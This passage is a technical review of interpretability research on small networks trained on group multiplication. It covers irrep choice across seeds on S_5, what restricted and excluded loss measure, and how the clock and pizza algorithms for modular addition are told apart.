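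ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

The sign circuit therefore multiplies perfectly, even though two thirds of its neurons' variance is a by-product. Chughtai and colleagues often found exactly four sign neurons in a network.

They expected the larger matrices to work similarly, and gave a four-neuron formula for multiplying any two numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. But the formula needs a constant of −1 inside every ReLU. Their hidden layer has no bias to supply it, and a constant in the embeddings would have shown up outside the sign and standard subspaces, where there was almost nothing, so the main network must do something else for the standard irrep.

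### Fifty seeds on S_5

To compare seeds, the team trained 50 one-hidden-layer networks on S_5. The next table lists their results and the margin that each irrep's character would give if a network used it alone. The margins come from the standard character table of S_5 and are comparable because all irreducible characters of S_5 have the same average square.

| Irrep | Dimension | Margin | How often networks learned it |
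|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | Among the two most common |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 3 | Less often |
| 5d-a and 5d-b | 5 | 4 | Each about as often as standard-sign |
| 6d | 6 | 5 | Never |

The standard-sign irrep is the standard irrep with each matrix multiplied by the permutation's sign. Most networks had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, but some had more. If the margin alone determined which irreps networks learned, we would expect the six-dimensional irrep to be the most common, but no network used it.

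Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to tend to learn simple irreps, measuring simplicity by dimension. If so, no network would learn an irrep of more than four dimensions, and the choice between the two four-dimensional irreps, standard and standard-sign, would be arbitrary. Instead, networks learned five-dimensional irreps fairly often, and they learned standard clearly more often than standard-sign. Wu and colleagues later attributed this difference between the two to the number of neurons each one needs.

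The timing of learning also varied. Networks consistently learned the sign irrep early. The main network learned it at about epoch 250 and the standard irrep at about epoch 50,000. Networks did not learn the other irreps in strict order of dimension. One run with a different seed grokked in two stages. It began to generalise with the standard irrep, stalled, and improved again after learning a five-dimensional irrep at around epoch 100,000. Changing the hidden layer's width between 32 and 256 neurons had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned, although some small networks discarded the sign irrep late in training when they learned a larger one.

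### Seven groups and two architectures

The same study covers seven groups. It uses four seeds per group for both the one-hidden-layer network and the transformer, which gives 56 networks. Besides S_5, the groups are two cyclic groups; the dihedral groups D_59 and D_61, which contain the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides; S_6; and A_5, the 60 even permutations in S_5. The ranges below cover individual networks. The last column gives the average for each architecture, with the transformer second.

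| Group | Elements | Key irreps, one hidden layer | Key irreps, transformer | Logit variance explained | ρ(ab) share of neuron variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% | 12%, 17% |
| C_118 | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–99% | 13%, 17% |
| D_59 | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 46–68% | 12%, 11% |
| D_61 | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 41–59% | 12%, 11% |
| S_5 | 120 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% | 12%, 10% |
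| S_6 | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–66% | 9%, 9% |
| A_5 | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 25–63% | 10%, 8% |

In every row, the key irreps accounted on average for at least 93 per cent of the embeddings and unembeddings. When the team removed the key irreps from trained networks, performance collapsed. They concluded that all the networks use the same algorithm with different irreps, which supports weak universality. They rejected strong universality because the choice of irreps, their number and their order of appearance vary between seeds. They advised studying many networks for each task, in the hope of compiling a "periodic table" of the features that any one network might use.

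S_5 provides better evidence against strong universality than the cyclic groups do. The frequencies for a prime modulus are interchangeable, so there is no reason to expect networks trained from different seeds to learn the same one. In S_5, no relabelling that preserves the multiplication turns one irrep into another, so every network could have learned the same, best irreps. The choice still varied between seeds, but it was far from uniformly random, since sign and standard were the most common pair by a wide margin.

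### Does dimension set the order after all?

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, defend a version of the expectation that Chughtai's team gave up. Their networks receive k group elements and predict the product, so k = 2 is the task considered here. In their theory, a network with a polynomial activation and vanishingly small starting weights trains on every possible input, and it learns the irreps one at a time. When each element is a separate symbol, the next irrep is the remaining one with the highest value of

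1/(C·d)^((k−1)/2),

where d is the dimension and C is 1 for real irreps, including all those of S_5, and 2 for complex ones. For k = 2 the values are 1 for the sign irrep, 0.50 for the four-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. The small gaps would explain why the order was hard to detect. With longer sequences they widen: at k = 5, the value for four dimensions is 1.56 times the value for five, compared with 1.12 times at k = 2.

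Marchetti and colleagues describe the predicted order of learning irreps as a form of strong universality. It concerns only the order, because in their theory a sufficiently wide network eventually learns every irrep, so all seeds end up with the same set. Chughtai's networks, trained with weight decay on 40 per cent of the table, usually learned only a few irreps on the permutation groups. They also did not reliably follow the predicted order. A_5 has non-trivial irreps of dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5, and all four one-hidden-layer networks trained on it learned a larger irrep before a smaller one.

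*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* derives the same dependence on dimension, with the most that a neuron can gain from an irrep proportional to 1/√(C·d). Yet in its experiments on S_4, more neurons ended up with the higher-dimensional irreps. It attributes this to the random starting weights, which contain more of a large irrep than of a small one, a difference that training amplifies. The two results are compatible, because an irrep can be the first to grow quickly and still end up with few neurons. But the larger starting share should also help the six-dimensional irrep of S_5, which none of the 50 networks used. And since both explanations depend only on dimension, they cannot explain why networks used the standard irrep more often than standard-sign, which has the same dimension.

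### What the measurements cannot distinguish

A lookup table that gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0 provides a simple test of logit similarity. Its logits are an exact sum of characters, each weighted in proportion to its dimension. On S_5 the similarities would be 0.09 for the sign irrep, 0.37 for each four-dimensional irrep, 0.46 for each five-dimensional one and 0.55 for the six-dimensional one. All six would count as key, and together they would explain 100 per cent of the variance, more than in any trained network. Explaining a high share of the variance is therefore weak evidence of matrix multiplication. Finding that a network uses only two irreps is more informative, because it rules out such a table.

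Different circuits can also produce the same character. Wu and colleagues found networks that compute the sign of ab with two neurons instead of four. If s and t are the signs of a and b, the sum ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s) is 0 when the signs agree and 2 when they differ. Subtracting it from 1, which the unembedding bias supplies, gives st. Both circuits add the character of the sign irrep to the logits, so they cannot be distinguished by logit similarity.

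Conversely, networks with the same key irreps can have rather different logits. Two of the one-hidden-layer S_5 networks in the four-seed comparison used exactly the sign and standard irreps, but characters explained 85 per cent of the logit variance in one and 59 per cent in the other. Two of the transformers used the same pair, and characters explained 59.06 and 59.07 per cent of their logit variance. Classifying by key irreps alone would put all four networks in one class.

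The 85 per cent is also exceptional. Across the 40 networks trained on non-cyclic groups, the algorithm's prediction explains a median of about 53 per cent of the logit variance. The lowest value, 25 per cent, comes from a transformer with an unusually high test loss. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to ReLUs only approximating the matrix product, so that some of the leftover terms reach the logits. Alternatively, the logits may depend on abc⁻¹ in a way that characters cannot express. A function of abc⁻¹ on S_5 can take 120 independent values, but the characters, including the trivial one, span only seven dimensions. On a cyclic group, characters can express any function of a + b − c that is symmetric about the right answer, which may be why the fit there is so much better.

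Finding ρ(ab) in the neurons gives little evidence of how the network produced it. The logits are a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, so if the logits contain the character of abc⁻¹, some combination of neurons must contain entries of ρ(ab), however the network computed them. The team did recover the standard irrep's matrices from the activity, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But they first projected the activity onto the subspace spanned by the entries of ρ(ab), where everything is a combination of those entries, so the recovery mainly shows that all 16 entries are present.

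Projection can even become uninformative when a network uses many irreps. One of the A_5 networks used all four non-trivial irreps, whose subspaces cover 59 of the 60 dimensions. These subspaces explained over 99 per cent of its embeddings, but they would have explained about 98 per cent of a random matrix.

### How neurons could multiply matrices

Wu and colleagues call a neuron's list of weights irrep-sparse if it lies in one irrep's subspace. For a d-dimensional irrep ρ, such a list has the form f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) for some d × d matrix A, so a four-dimensional irrep leaves 16 free numbers. Wu and colleagues object that Chughtai's team identified the subspace but treated the ReLU step as a black box and did not ask which lists in the subspace the neurons use.

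The 2026 theory of spectral learning studies an idealised network with a squaring activation and small logits, trained on the whole table. It proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep (and its complex conjugate, if different). The rank of the matrix A also drops to one, so the list becomes f(g) = wᵀρ(g)v for two vectors v and w. The group element acts on v, and f(g) is the dot product of the result with w.

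The neuron's three lists are also related. For a real irrep, they are, up to scale, wᵀρ(a)v for the left input, vᵀρ(b)u for the right input and wᵀρ(c)u for the output. This generalises the phase relation in modular addition. Squaring the sum of the two inputs produces, among other terms, twice the product of wᵀρ(a)v and vᵀρ(b)u. If several neurons share w and u while their vectors v form a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the space, these products add up to wᵀρ(a)ρ(b)u, which is wᵀρ(ab)u. Together, the neurons compute one component of the matrix product, although each handles only single numbers.

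Other neurons have to cancel the unwanted squares. Marchetti and colleagues construct an exact solution for two inputs that uses 12d³ neurons for a d-dimensional irrep, or 768 when d = 4. A better arrangement might need fewer, but Chughtai's main network had only 119 standard neurons, which used ReLU.

In ReLU networks the lists have a similar form. Wu and colleagues found irrep sparsity in all the S_5 networks they examined. In the networks they could explain, which were only about half, each neuron's input lists were built from pairs of vectors in this way. In many of the others, the neurons were just as sparse but did not fit together as the explanation required.

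## What do restricted and excluded loss establish?

Spectra and projections show which frequencies or irreps a trained network contains, but a network can contain a frequency without depending on it. Nanda and colleagues tested for dependence by deleting parts of the logits and measuring how the loss changed. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is the loss when they are removed. Chughtai and colleagues adapted both measures to other groups.

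### Computing the two losses

The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A uniform guess among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The main run's loss on unseen questions was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the wrong answers together received, on average, about one four-millionth of the probability.

Both measures start with the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits. For restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant term and the 20 products that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, where w_k is 2πk/p. They set everything else to zero, convert back to logits and compute the loss. The same products can also form waves in a − b, so the filter restricts the frequencies but doesn't fully determine how the network uses them.

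Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training data alone, with the key frequencies set to zero and the rest kept. It uses only training data because its purpose is to find out how much of the network's success on those examples comes from memorization.

### Why memorisation survives exclusion

Suppose a network has memorized its training answers, giving each right answer a logit of L and every other answer 0. If this table covered all 12,769 questions, it would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Each frequency would contribute 2L/113 to the right answer's logit, so removing five would lower that logit by 10/113, or about 9 per cent. If the table covered only the 30 per cent of questions used in training, removing five would lower the logit on those questions by about 3 per cent, and the network would still answer them correctly and almost as confidently.

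*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) measures a similar spread in a network with the same five key frequencies as the main run. On average, random planes of input patterns had 9.5 per cent of their energy in the ten key directions, close to the 10/113 expected by chance. But when a network's logits consist of five waves, removing those waves leaves nothing useful.

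The complete table is also a good comparison for the trained networks because, with L = 20, its loss is about the same as theirs. The last row below is calculated using five frequencies, and the other rows show the four extra seeds that Nanda and colleagues trained.

| Network | Full loss | Key frequencies removed | Everything else removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
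| Seed 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 4 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Complete lookup table | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 |

The lookup table gives the correct output for every input, including those outside the training set, yet it still works after exclusion. Exclusion therefore detects whether a solution is concentrated in a few frequencies, not whether it generalises. A wide network that used all 56 frequencies would also still work after five were removed.

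Restricted accuracy is also a weak test. Because every wave peaks at the right answer, the lookup table would keep perfect accuracy after restriction to any five frequencies, even ones picked at random. Its loss would rise to 3.1, however, so loss is more informative here. In the trained networks, restriction lowered the loss, which could not have happened if the deleted terms had contributed much to the networks' performance.

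### Deletions in the main run

Nanda and colleagues made several such deletions in the main run. One kept 40 Fourier components of the logits and deleted the other 12,729. The 40 are the 20 products plus, for each key frequency, the four single waves in a or b. The loss fell by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This improvement is small, since it amounts to adding about 1.2 to the right answer's logit lead over the other answers, and a loss this low already requires a lead of 15 or more. But it shows that the deleted components, on balance, slightly hurt performance. Removing any single key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

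The same pattern held one step earlier, in the neurons. Projecting their activity onto the ten directions that feed the key frequencies halved the loss, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess because the remaining activity favours wrong answers. The strictest test kept only the parts of each neuron's activity proportional to cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the key frequencies, which excludes waves in a − b, and the loss fell to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

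### Three phases of training

Computing both losses throughout training shows changes that the ordinary loss curves hide. Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
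| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase, excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is learning its training answers without the key frequencies. In the second, the training loss stays low but excluded loss rises, so the network is relying more on the key frequencies for those answers. Performance on unseen questions does not improve yet, because the memorised part of the logits still interferes. Restriction removes that part, so restricted loss starts to fall before the test loss does. The test loss drops in the third phase, when weight decay removes most of what the network had memorised. Without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised.

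The other four seeds went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but completed the later phases at different times. Chughtai and colleagues found the same sequence in their main S_5 network, but it was much slower, with circuit formation lasting until about epoch 87,000 and cleanup until about epoch 120,000.

These curves can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest. They report broadly similar curves.

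### Restriction on other groups

Chughtai and colleagues apply the filter to the neurons' activity instead of the logits. For restricted loss, they keep only the parts that correspond to ρ(ab) for the key irreps, and for excluded loss they remove those parts. In their main S_5 network, removing the standard irrep raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that a uniform guess among the 120 permutations would give. Removing the sign irrep raised the loss only to 0.0009, so the network still performed well, although the correct answer's logit lead shrank by about 6.

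They also ran both tests on the 56 networks of their seven-group comparison. Excluded loss was worse than a uniform guess on average in every case. The averages for restriction were less uniform:

| Group | One hidden layer, full | Restricted | Transformer, full | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 |
| C_118 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0036 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.255 |
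| D_59 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D_61 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| S_5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S_6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A_5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 | 0.00077 |

The paper's summary that restriction does not affect performance overstates the results for the cyclic groups. Restriction raised the loss in 14 of the 16 cyclic-group networks, usually by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It also raised the loss in six of the other 40 networks, all six of them transformers, but lowered it in all eight networks trained on S_5. The average restricted loss of 0.255 for C_118 comes mostly from one seed, whose restricted loss was 1.01. The other three seeds had restricted losses between 0.0016 and 0.0032. These correspond to about 99.7 per cent confidence in the right answer, but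 they are roughly 10,000 or more times the full losses.

Chughtai and colleagues do not explain the increase. Their C_113 transformers have the same architecture and task as those of Nanda and colleagues, in which restriction lowered the loss. Filtering the neurons instead of the logits cannot fully explain the difference, since the strictest filter on the neurons also lowered the loss in Nanda's main run. The training also differed. In their main settings, Chughtai and colleagues used 40 per cent of the table and 250,000 epochs, while Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent and 40,000.

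The results for individual seeds suggest that the lists of key irreps were incomplete. At least 1.5 per cent of the embedding or of the neuron-to-logit map lay outside the key irreps in 12 of the 14 transformers where restriction raised the loss, but in only two of the 14 where restriction lowered the loss.

Another hint comes from the one-hidden-layer networks for C_118. The network that improved under restriction had six key frequencies and the double of each one (31 and 56, for example, because twice 31 is 62, which counts as the same frequency as 56 mod 118). Each of the other three lacked the double of one early frequency. ReLU neurons produce waves at twice their input frequency, so restriction may have deleted a double that these three networks were using. But one C_113 network also lacked a double and improved anyway, so this can't be a complete explanation.

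Cyclic groups are also more sensitive to small omissions, because a sum of cosine waves often comes close to its maximum at a wrong answer. The C_118 network with a restricted loss of 1.01 had key frequencies 17 and 29, plus the sign irrep. The two cosines sum to 2 at the right answer and 1.90 at an answer 49 steps away. For S_5, the sum of the sign and standard characters is 3 higher at the right answer than at the closest wrong one. A small extra term could therefore matter a great deal in the C_118 network but hardly at all in an S_5 network.

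### What passing in every seed means

All five of Nanda's networks passed both tests, but each was scored on its own key frequencies. The result therefore supports the claim that each network's answers depend on some small set of frequencies, but not the stronger claim that the same set works for every network. In the terms used earlier, it is evidence for a shared family but not for shared features.

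Each network passes with its own list of frequencies, but to test for shared features, we would have to use one seed's list on another seed's network. Seed 1 uses {2, 9, 19, 31} and seed 2 uses {40, 44, 53}, so they have no frequency in common. Suppose each network's logits contain only waves at its own frequencies. If we keep only seed 1's frequencies in seed 2's logits, all three waves disappear and only the constant is left. The constant is the same for every answer, so the network gives each of the 113 answers the same probability and its loss is 4.73. Removing seed 1's frequencies instead would not change seed 2's loss. Seed 1's network would fail both tests in the same way with seed 2's list.

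The result is less clear when the lists overlap. Seeds 1 and 3 share frequency 31, so the same test would leave one wave in seed 3's logits. Ideally, that wave would be enough to rank every right answer first, so the network would pass if we looked only at accuracy. But if the wave's height were 50, the loss would be about 1.9, because several neighbouring answers would score almost as high as the right one.

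On S_5, a cross-test could succeed for some pairs of seeds. Two of Chughtai's four transformers used the sign and standard irreps, so each would pass when restricted to the other's irreps. The other two used the sign and standard-sign irreps. If one of the first two were restricted to those, it would keep only the sign irrep, which cannot separate the right answer from 59 others, and its loss would be at least ln 60, or about 4.09.

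### Removing frequencies one by one

Later studies removed frequencies in stages. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, on addition mod 113. It used six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Removing any one of them from the unembedding left at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. Removing them cumulatively gave:

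| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% (chance) |

This is consistent with Nanda's finding that every key frequency matters, because Nanda's team measured loss and Rangamani measured accuracy. A network that loses a frequency can still rank every right answer first, but with a smaller lead, which raises the loss without lowering accuracy. The row with 6.2 per cent shows that frequency 20 alone is not enough in a real network. It would be enough if the logits were a pure wave, but the lead it gives the right answer is so small that slight imperfections overwhelm it.

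A theorem by McCracken and colleagues helps explain why networks have more frequencies than the task requires. They prove that, for modulus n, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough for margins to grow at least in proportion to log n. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically with n.

Neither of these removal experiments included a comparison with randomly chosen sets of the same size, but the ranking test in *Grokking Can Be Steered* did. That test filters the first layer's weights, which affects everything the network computes afterwards. Averaged over five seeds, keeping the top six of the 15 frequencies gave 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent for keeping six random ones. Removing the top six left accuracy at 19 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for removing six random ones.

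The control matters most when the modulus is small. Eight random frequencies out of 15 gave 58 per cent accuracy, since any such set includes many that the network uses. The same experiment shows that networks can differ in how many frequencies they rely on. When the training rule gave every neuron a gradient of equal size, the top six frequencies gave only 69 per cent accuracy instead of 86, because the networks relied on more frequencies.

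### Different mechanisms in the same subspace

These deletions act on a subspace, meaning all the patterns that certain waves or matrix entries can form. Two mechanisms whose useful output lies in the same subspace will therefore pass the same tests, even if they compute that output differently.

The clock and the pizza are an example we can work out exactly. For one frequency, the clock's logit is cos(w_k(a + b − c)). As *Grokking Can Be Steered* writes it, the pizza's logit is the same wave multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which depends on the difference between the inputs. Restriction to the key frequency replaces this factor with its average, 2/π or about 0.64. This removes the only difference in form between the two logits and leaves the pizza with the clock's logit at 64 per cent of its height. Exclusion doesn't help much to tell them apart either, because the part of the pizza's logit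 that survives it favours the right answer for some differences a − b and wrong answers for others, so the loss would still rise sharply.

The clock's wave explains 2 × (2/π)², or 0.81, of the pizza's variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found the same value with artificial logits, and found that the pizza's formula also explains 0.81 of the clock's variance. A network that performs well after restriction could therefore be using either mechanism.

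The same problem affects S_5. A neuron that detects whether a permutation puts a particular object in a particular place is testing membership in a coset. As a function on the group, its activity is a constant plus a pattern in the standard irrep's subspace. Excluding the standard irrep would therefore disable a network that combined information about such cosets, just as it would disable one that multiplied the irrep's matrices.

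## Can two networks share frequencies and still compute differently?

Zhong and colleagues argue that two networks can share frequencies and still compute differently, and give the Clock and Pizza algorithms as examples. They devised two scores to tell these algorithms apart. A second group later trained many more networks, found that neither score always separates the two, and concluded that both are versions of one solution.

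### Two ways to add on a circle

For a key frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle, at the points E_a = (cos wa, sin wa) and E_b = (cos wb, sin wb). A network has one such circle for each key frequency.

The clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

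These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. The dot product of that point with (cos wc, sin wc) gives the logit for candidate c:

Q(clock) = cos w(a + b − c).

The right answer gets a logit of 1 whatever the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the inputs.

The pizza averages the two points instead, which takes only addition. The midpoint is

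(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network must identify which line a midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network must give the same output for opposite directions. It must also double the angle, because the midpoint's angle is half that of a + b.

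Absolute values do both jobs. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Setting t = w(a + b)/2 gives a good approximation to cos w(a + b), and a similar combination gives the sine. The length of the midpoint vector stays in the result as a factor, so the logit is

Q(pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

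Trained networks spread the doubling over many neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with constant attention, in which every position gets the same weight whatever the inputs are. As in He and colleagues' network, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase φ. The phases are also spread fairly evenly, so the sum over a frequency's neurons approximates an integral over φ:

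∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and in the main network studied, the rectangles' total area differed from the true area by only 3 to 5 per cent.

The distance factor does not depend on these details. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the coordinates that uses the same weights for a and b equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b. They therefore identify a pizza by this factor in the logits rather than by any particular arrangement of neurons.

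### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The pizza algorithm is less reliable when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. With p = 113, k = 1, a = 56 and b = 0, the two points are 178.4 degrees apart. The factor |cos(56π/113)| is about 0.014, so all the logits from this circle shrink to 1.4 per cent of what the clock algorithm would give. The right answer still has the highest logit, but its lead over the nearest rival falls from about 0.0015 to 0.00002, so a tiny error in the weights could reverse the order. With an even modulus, two points can be exactly opposite, and their midpoint then doesn't determine their sum. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

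A second frequency can work for a pair where the first nearly fails. At k = 2, a difference of 56 becomes 112 steps around a circle of 113, so the two points are neighbours and the factor is 0.9996. Every frequency has some differences for which its factor is close to zero. For frequency 14, this happens when the numbers are 4 apart, because 14 × 4 = 56.

Suppose that a pizza network used the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main run, with equal weight on each. Its factors for two differences would be:

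| Frequency | Inputs 4 apart | Inputs 56 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 35 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 41 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 42 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 52 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The sum is the right answer's logit. A clock with the same frequencies would give 5 for every pair. The pizza gives 3.6 for numbers 56 apart and 1.8 for numbers 4 apart, and nearly all of that 1.8 comes from frequencies 35 and 52. The two networks would have identical frequency lists and could answer every question correctly, but the pizza would give some right answers much lower logits than others.

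Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in a trained network with p = 59. They kept only the first two principal components of its embedding, the directions in which the vectors vary most, which left a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular values of a − b. Keeping three circles gave 91.4 per cent. When they did the same to a network they classified as a clock, accuracy did not depend on a − b, and three circles gave 100 per cent.

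The pizza network also had a second kind of circle, which they call an accompanying pizza. It places the inputs at double the frequency, 2k, but contributes to the logits at frequency k:

−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c).

For nearly opposite inputs, cos w(a − b) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer where the ordinary pizza is weak. The term mattered little in this network by the end of training, since deleting the accompanying circles left accuracy at 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles form early to compensate for the pizza's weakness and that weight decay then shrinks them.

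### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two scores.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether the network responds in the same way to small changes in either input's embedding. For a question (a, b) and a candidate c, they compute the gradient of the logit Q_abc with respect to E_a, which shows how the logit changes as E_a moves, and the gradient with respect to E_b. The score is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients over a set S of triples:

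s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b).

"The Clock and the Pizza" used 100 random triples to compute the score, which is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way. In a pure pizza they do, because the logits depend only on E_a + E_b. In an exact clock with one frequency, the gradient for a points at the angle w(c − b) and the gradient for b at the angle w(c − a). Their similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs. The two gradients can differ at a given pair even though a + b = b + a, because that rule only requires the logits to stay the same when the inputs trade places.

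Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of right answers. Let L(i, j) be the logit that the network gives to i + j when the inputs are i and j. The score is

q = [(1/p) Σ_d std_i L(i, i + d)] / std_(i,j) L(i, j).

The numerator is the standard deviation of the right-answer logit among pairs with the same difference d, averaged over all differences. The denominator is the standard deviation over all pairs. In a pure pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same right-answer logit, so q = 0. If the logit's variation is unrelated to the difference, q is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

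Their two example networks score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | Learned, as in a standard transformer |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Classification | Pizza | Clock |

One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, calling Model A the clock, but the scores, the logit patterns and the rest of the text all show that it is the pizza.

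Model B differs from an exact clock, which would score 0 on gradient symmetricity rather than 33 per cent. Its distance irrelevance (q) of 0.85 is also hard to interpret. In an exact clock, right-answer logits do not vary, so q would be zero divided by zero, and the 0.85 describes variation that the clock formula does not predict. After isolating Model B's circles, Zhong and colleagues found that these logits varied with a + b, and they guessed that the network's last step was imperfect.

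With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in all of Model A's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Because the two formulas overlap so much, only the gap between these figures is evidence for the pizza formula.

### Attention, width and other solutions

To find out what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues mixed the learned attention matrix M with a matrix J in which every entry is 1:

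M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

The attention rate α is 1 for a standard transformer and 0 for constant attention. (Yip and colleagues reverse these values when describing this work.) At a width of 128, networks changed from pizza-like to clock-like scores quite sharply as the rate rose. In wider networks the change came at a higher rate, and the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues explain that attention has less influence in wider networks because the linear layers gain capacity with width, while each attention weight remains a single number.

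However, the architecture does not determine which algorithm a network learns. "The Clock and the Pizza" extends the pattern to a standard transformer with a width of 1,024. After several attempts, this produced a network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which make it a pizza by the paper's criteria despite its full attention. In another standard transformer, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared. The paper also suggests that hybrids exist, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

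This map of the clock and pizza methods leaves out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues included only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task. Among transformers with two, three and four layers, the shares were about 10, 12 and 6 per cent. The other networks had embeddings with shapes such as lines and three-dimensional looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future work.

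The appendix by Zhong and colleagues also covers simpler networks without attention. Those that add the two embeddings before the hidden layer mostly resembled pizzas, and more strongly with an extra layer. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of one of the deeper networks and found that each hidden unit contributed to only one pizza, with 44 units contributing to the first. Networks that instead placed the embeddings side by side, giving each input its own weights, had very high distance irrelevance and less often had circular embeddings. When the embeddings were circular, the logits resembled a clock's but didn't quite match them. Because these networks have no attention, a clock-like score cannot by itself show that attention multiplies the inputs.

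### Clock-like logits from a network that averages

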